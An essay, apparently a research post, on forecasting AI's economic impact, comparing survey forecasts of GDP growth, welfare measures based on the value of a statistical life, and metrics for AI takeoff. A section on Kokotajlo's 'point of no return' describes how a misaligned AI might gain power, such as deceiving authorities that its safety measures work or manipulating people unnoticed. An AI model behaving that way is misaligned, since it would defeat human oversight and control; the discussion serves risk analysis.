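- **How quickly firms can use it.** The OECD economists expect licensing, liability and regulation to slow adoption. Goldman Sachs expects investors to pay for whatever is profitable and the obstacles to give way.
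- **Whether AI can do research.** If it can't, it may raise output once and leave long-run growth much as it was, as earlier technologies did. If it can, growth may keep accelerating.

Shenk suggests ways to test these assumptions. Pay gaps between occupations should narrow if AI learns the harder tasks, and AI should spread through health care if regulation is only a minor obstacle. If AI can do research, scientific output should start to grow with computing power instead of the number of researchers.

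### Asking everyone the same question

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, allows a fairer comparison because five groups answered the same questions between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and only around 3% of the invited experts completed it.

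Respondents forecast the average annual growth of US real GDP in 2025–29 and 2045–49. They gave an overall forecast and one for each of three scenarios, which describe what AI can do by the end of 2030 as cheaply and reliably as a person:

- **Slow:** AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days, and robots can load a dishwasher as fast as most people.
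- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can fix the plumbing in any home.

The scenarios don't specify how widely firms use the technology. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. The table shows each group's median growth forecast, with the two AI groups combined.

| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid |
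|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The paper's summary figure for rapid progress, around 4%, is the median across all groups for 2045–49.

The groups agreed far more than the public debate suggests. Even with rapid AI progress, the AI professionals' median growth forecast for the late 2040s was less than two percentage points above the economists'. But a quarter of the AI professionals expected growth of 10% or more, and the sample may not include people as optimistic as Amodei or Aschenbrenner. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey displayed past growth prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards it.

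The survey's definition of growth could hide a short boom, but probably not a large one. It used five-year averages, whereas a single year of 30% growth can count as explosive. One such year and four years at 3% would average almost 8%, more than twice the economists' median. The survey also did not cover 2030–44, and one economist pointed out that growth could be slower in 2045–49 if the main wave of adoption came earlier. Yet with rapid progress the median economist expected the typical household to earn $100,000 in 2050, only 24% more than in 2023 after inflation. That is hard to reconcile with a boom whose gains were widely shared. Someone could still expect explosive growth after 2050, as Davidson's forecasts run to 2100.

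### GDP, productivity and electricity in one survey

The survey also asked about several other outcomes, so we can compare one group's answers across measures. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median economist expected annual growth in 2045–49 of 2.5% in total factor productivity, 3.5% in GDP and 4.0% in labour productivity. Labour productivity grows faster than GDP partly because economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall, from 62% to 55% by 2050 in this scenario. Karger and colleagues attribute a little over half of that fall to AI.

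Economists expected AI's share of American electricity use to rise from 1% in 2024 to 4% in 2030, or to 7.4% with rapid progress. If total electricity use stayed the same, AI's use would grow by about 40% a year in the rapid scenario, while GDP would grow by 3.3%. The same economists therefore forecast explosive growth in one physical measure and ordinary growth in GDP.

They might still reject a forecast that all industrial output will double every year. The survey asked what household robots would be able to do by 2030, but not how many robots there would be, how much energy the whole economy would use or how much the AI sector would produce. But even with rapid progress, the median economist expected 8% of the labour force to work in mining, construction and manufacturing in 2050, down from 13% now. An industrial explosion driven by robots would probably leave far fewer people than that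 in those jobs.

### Is the disagreement about AI or economics?

Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about how quickly firms will adopt it or how well it can replace people.

Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the spread of the forecasts. They turned each respondent's low, middle and high forecasts into a probability distribution, pooled the distributions, and calculated how much of the total variance came from each source. For this purpose they merged the slow and moderate scenarios. The results for economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2025–29 were:

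| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the scenario | 0.3% |

By this calculation, about 98% of the disagreement between economists concerned AI's effect on growth, and 2% concerned how capable AI would become. The shares for 2045–49 are similar.

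This is evidence against Cunningham's view, but it is weaker than it looks. The typical economist thought rapid AI progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. If two economists both expect that effect, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 50%, their overall growth forecasts differ by only 0.4 points. If they both expected it to add 20 points, their forecasts would differ by eight. Disagreement about AI progress therefore looks unimportant largely because these economists expected even very capable AI to add little to GDP growth.

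The scenarios are also broad. People would choose the rapid one whether they imagine AI slightly better than the best human experts or vastly beyond them. Karger and colleagues accept that this could make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics, though they think the effect is small. Forecasts from a separate panel support their interpretation. In February 2026, the panel's members gave rapid progress a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

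### The gap between what AI can do and what it does

A large gap remains even when both sides assume capable AI. The surveyed economists expected growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, more than 15 years after AI was assumed to surpass people at most work. Korinek and Suh's scenario gives 18%. Both figures are for GDP, so a difference in metrics can't explain the gap.

Part of the gap might arise because GDP growth can slow when consumer goods become cheap and their share of spending falls. Korinek and Suh's model leaves out this effect because it combines all tasks into one kind of output. One surveyed economist raised a related point, writing that many uses of ChatGPT don't show up in GDP and that cheaper medical diagnoses could even reduce it. But the economists' more common reasons for expecting modest growth were slow adoption, past growth rates, an ageing population, political trouble, and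 shortages of energy and chips.

The main difference is that machines in Korinek and Suh's model take over a task as soon as they can do it, whereas the economists expected a long delay. Even with rapid progress, the median economist thought generative AI would assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth in 2030 but a weaker one for the late 2040s, since computers took 20 years to adopt and electricity 40, according to Shenk, and AI could help with its own adoption.

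Measurement matters more among people who already accept full automation. Trammell gives roughly even odds that, even with full automation, growth would peak below ten times today's rate, mostly because goods in fixed supply could dominate spending. Most of the surveyed economists doubted an earlier step in the explosive forecasts, that firms would quickly hand the work over to machines.

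## Which measure suits which question?

The economists in that survey gave careful answers about GDP, but someone planning a power grid or worried about losing control of AI needs a forecast of something else. Trammell doubts that any single number could replace GDP and expects that different questions about how fast the world will change will need different variables.

### How well will people live?

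Real GDP per person is one of the best measures for comparing countries in the same year, or one country over a few years. The libertarian Cato Institute's *gdp good actually* calls it a "pretty darn good baseline" for living standards, and Trammell agrees that it works well for such comparisons. It is much less useful for choosing between possible futures, because the future with slower GDP growth might have more kinds of goods.

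Surveys like those behind GDP-B can put a value on particular new goods. Trammell and Jones try to measure at once everything that makes life worth living, using what people will pay to stay alive. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, from Faster, Please!, gives an example of the raw data. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in 10,000, employers pay 10,000 such workers an extra $10 million in total for each additional expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life (VSL).

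The VSL rises when life gets better, but also when people get richer and miss each dollar less. Trammell and Jones separate the two causes in three steps:

1. Write W for the utility someone can expect from the rest of their life, and m for the utility of one more dollar of spending. Dying costs W, and dividing by m turns that loss into dollars, so VSL = W ÷ m.
2. Someone who saves a dollar at an interest rate i has 1 + i dollars next year. If they are content with how much they save, those dollars must be worth as much to them as the dollar they gave up. Suppose they discount next year's utility at a rate ρ because they are impatient. Then m must be falling by about i − ρ a year.
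3. Since W = VSL × m, its growth rate is the sum of the other two:

growth in W = growth in VSL + ρ − i

The method needs no deflator to correct for inflation, which is the part of real GDP that new goods make least reliable. If prices rise faster, the VSL in dollars grows faster and m falls faster, so the two effects cancel.

Trammell and Jones applied the formula to the United States with a ρ of 1%. The figures are annual percentages.

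| Period | Growth in VSL | Interest rate | Growth in lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–50 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| 1950–60 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1960–70 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 1970–80 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4 | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

In one estimate, growth of 2.3% a year for 84 years makes lifetime utility about seven times as high. A second estimate, which assumes that the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income, gives a fivefold increase. The usual method, which applies a fixed utility function to growth in real consumption, gives only about a doubling. Trammell and Jones think the results differ because new and better goods raise the limit on how much utility people can get from spending.

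But the table also shows lifetime utility falling by about a fifth since 1980, which is hard to believe. The problem may be the data, because the figures up to 1980 come from a study of young men's wages in dangerous jobs, while the 2024 figure is the US Department of Transportation's $13.7 million. In an earlier post, *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell worried that we would learn little from combining the two sources, because different methods give such different values.

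The results are also very sensitive to the interest rate. Trammell and Jones use the rate on short-term government debt plus one percentage point, because investors accept a low return on such debt for its convenience. In the version based on income, adding two points instead of one cuts the gain in lifetime utility since 1940 from fivefold to about twofold. Adding three eliminates the gain, and adding four leaves Americans with less than half the lifetime utility they had in 1940. According to Faster, Please!, the paper calls its calculation "just suggestive", which seems right.

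People may also have become keener to avoid death for other reasons, such as losing their belief in heaven. In his earlier post, Trammell took the result as weak evidence for several explanations, including that one and a change in people's beliefs about how dangerous their jobs are.

Trammell and Jones hope that benefits of AI that are missing from GDP will show up in the value of a statistical life (VSL). That could work for slow changes, but explosive growth would make the measure much harder to use. If interest rates reached 30%, the formula would subtract 29 points from the growth of the VSL, so a small percentage error in either number could turn a large gain into a loss. Researchers would also need new VSL estimates every year, but the historical series has only one per decade.

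Trammell also tentatively recommends ordinary GDP growth for judging how fast the world will seem to be changing, provided that people pay attention to things roughly in proportion to what they spend on them. Free online content is an exception, since it takes up a far larger share of people's time than of their spending.

### When will AI become transformative, or dangerous?

Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* used GDP to define how suddenly such AI arrives. In a "slow takeoff", world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year.

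Kokotajlo (2020) objected to both definitions in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He cared most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and the loss of control would both be effects of AI, but AI might need different abilities to cause each, and they might take different amounts of time. He compared using GDP to predict AI to using global temperatures to predict how much coal and oil people will burn.

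Kokotajlo thought the point of no return would probably come before economic growth sped up. An AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could still be worth the money as a political faction's secret strategist. Speeding up the world economy means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms. Taking power may be quicker, as it was when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system with bad aims might only have to persuade the authorities that its safety measures had worked and that the people asking for more were paranoid.

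He also offered a historical precedent. By 1700 European empires ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. The precedent is weaker than it looks because world totals can hide an early change in the leading countries. Britain's population, for example, more than doubled between 1500 and 1700, while the previous doubling had taken about 500 years. In a later review of his essay, Kokotajlo wrote that he took Christiano's objection to the precedent seriously.

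Some replies strengthened Kokotajlo's case. Matthew Barnett pointed out that general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and the computer, have tended to arrive well before the productivity growth they cause. Growth can slow at first while firms pay to reorganise. Another commenter asked whether a hostile AI system might manipulate people without paying them, leaving GDP unchanged. Kokotajlo agreed this was possible.

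According to Kokotajlo, Christiano was not persuaded and still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because developers can release AI products much faster than earlier technologies. A system could then boost the economy for months or years before a much better one replaced it. So far, AI has improved enormously while adding perhaps a few tenths of a percentage point to American growth. That supports Kokotajlo's claim that AI can become far more capable without a matching rise in GDP, but it doesn't show whether people would lose control before growth accelerated.

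Some of these objections apply less to Cotra's definition than to Christiano's. It assumes that people use the software wherever doing so is profitable, so slow adoption doesn't matter. It is more vulnerable to the arguments about preferences and scarce goods. Trammell sees a one in four chance that growth would peak below ten times today's rate even if machines made everything. In that case, AI could do every job without ever counting as transformative under this definition.

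Whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast under Christiano's definition depends heavily on how fast AI output grows. In a comment on *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, he assumed AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI and people produce equal amounts. Assuming human output grows by 3% a year, the total has risen 2.2-fold in the previous four years, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output grows tenfold every year, the total rises by only about 26% in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff is fast.

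Christiano had by then raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. He expected the takeoff to be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending on how much value they assigned to AI research. He thought the biggest question was probably how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative, and that tens of trillions of dollars a year would make a slow takeoff very likely.

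A GDP definition fails after a catastrophe, though Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says it would probably still work if someone could put a dollar value on whatever AI systems built for themselves after wiping out humanity.

Kokotajlo proposed watching five other things in the period before the point of no return: smaller failures that people can learn from, how varied the AI systems are, how worried people have become, how many groups are at the frontier, and how strange the world is getting. A commenter, Ofer, suggested adding whether the most influential people see each major ability coming a year ahead. These are closer to what matters than GDP, but forecasters could easily disagree about whether the world had become strange enough. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* suggests the more practical approach of asking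 which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists. That change showed up in the number of typists but not in GDP. For AI, the equivalent might be the number of people still employed in a particular job, or the share of an AI company's experiments that run without human help.

### How powerful will a country be?

GDP is a poor guide to military and industrial strength if the relevant goods are getting much cheaper. Suppose a country doubles its production of drones every year for five years while the price of a drone halves each year. By the end, it makes 32 times as many drones for the same money. If drones account for 0.5% of spending throughout, they add only about half a percentage point a year to real GDP growth, an increase that a rival could easily overlook.

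A better forecast of military strength would count drones, along with the chips, steel and explosives needed to make more. Industrial energy use and the number of robots show how much industry a country could switch to making weapons. The growth rate also matters, because if robots can double every year, a country with a quarter as many as its rival is only two years behind.

However, counts of machines don't measure quality, and a thousand drones are of little use if the enemy can jam them. Governments also hide what they have, so the counts may be incomplete. Kokotajlo imagines a cold war in which the superpowers keep most of the best AI research off the market, so sales figures would not include it either.

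### How fast will the economy use up natural resources?

Trammell recommends tracking energy use to measure how quickly we "spend the cosmic endowment" (all the resources that humanity could ever reach). Energy use is also the most practical measure for more immediate concerns, such as whether there is room for more solar farms or whether data centres will raise household bills.

Forecasters need to say whether they mean primary energy or electricity. A coal plant wastes more than half of its heat, so replacing it with solar panels can reduce a country's recorded primary energy use while its electricity supply stays the same. A total also doesn't show who uses the energy, so a forecast about household bills needs separate figures for data centres, as in Korinek's absorption accounts. And energy is a poor proxy for resources such as copper ore or unspoilt beaches, which are better measured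 in tonnes and kilometres.

### How much tax will governments collect, and what will happen to interest rates?

Governments collect taxes in money, so revenue depends on nominal incomes. By Korinek and McKelvey's estimates, a 20% tax on the value added of the US AI sector would have raised about $21 billion in 2024 and $50 billion in 2025. A treasury that based its forecast on the sector's real growth would have expected more than $550 billion in 2025.

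Official GDP can miss part of the income too. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that American growth has been about 0.3 percentage points higher than reported, because the figures leave out most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States, where it designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. The gap could reach two percentage points by 2028. A tax revenue forecast should therefore use company profits as well as GDP. It should also separate wages from profits, because governments usually tax them differently. An AI-sector account could help separate them, but Korinek and McKelvey's can't yet because it assumes fixed profit margins.

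Interest rates depend on prices as well as on how fast machines multiply. If one robot can become 1.8 robots in a year, but the price of robots falls by 40% over the same year, the 1.8 robots are worth only 8% more than the first one was. The owner therefore earns 8% rather than 80%. Someone forecasting interest rates would also need to forecast inflation, since nominal incomes and interest rates can both rise without anyone being able to buy more.

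### Writing a forecast that nobody can misread

A good forecast question names the quantity, the price basis, the region, the period and the source, because leaving out any of them can change the answer. For example, growth of 1% over three months is about 4% at an annual rate, and a statistical agency may later revise either figure.

A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* was about 80% confident that language models would not push "annual GDP growth above 20% in the next 10 years". The forecast doesn't specify a country, or whether one year above 20% would be enough. It also requires someone to work out how much of the growth language models caused. Here are three precise versions for the ten years from 2027:

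1. **Real GDP.** In any calendar year from 2027 to 2036, will US real GDP, in chained dollars, be at least 20% above its highest level in any earlier year, according to the figures on the Bureau of Economic Analysis's website at the end of 2037?
2. **AI-inclusive GDP.** In any calendar year from 2027 to 2036, will the value added of the US AI sector, at current prices and by Korinek and McKelvey's 2026 method, equal at least 20% of nominal US GDP, as the Bureau reports it at the end of 2037?
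3. **Physical output.** In any calendar year from 2027 to 2036, will the world generate at least 20% more electricity, in terawatt-hours, than in any earlier year, according to the International Energy Agency's figures at the end of 2037?

The real GDP question uses Erdil and Besiroglu's rule for excluding recoveries. All three questions leave out the cause of the growth, because nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without AI. A forecaster who cares about the cause could give separate probabilities for futures with slow and rapid AI progress, as in the Chicago Fed survey.

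The AI question uses a share of GDP because 20% growth would be too low a threshold for a sector whose nominal value added has been more than doubling every year. AI GDP was 0.8% of American GDP in 2025. If nominal GDP grew by 5% a year, AI GDP would have to grow by about 40% a year to reach a fifth of the total by 2036. Measuring both in current prices also avoids disputes over how much better each year's models are.

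The commenter might give these questions three very different probabilities, and we could learn little about danger from any of them. In the same comment, the commenter was about 80% confident that AI persuasion would become a mainstream concern or sway major political events within the decade.
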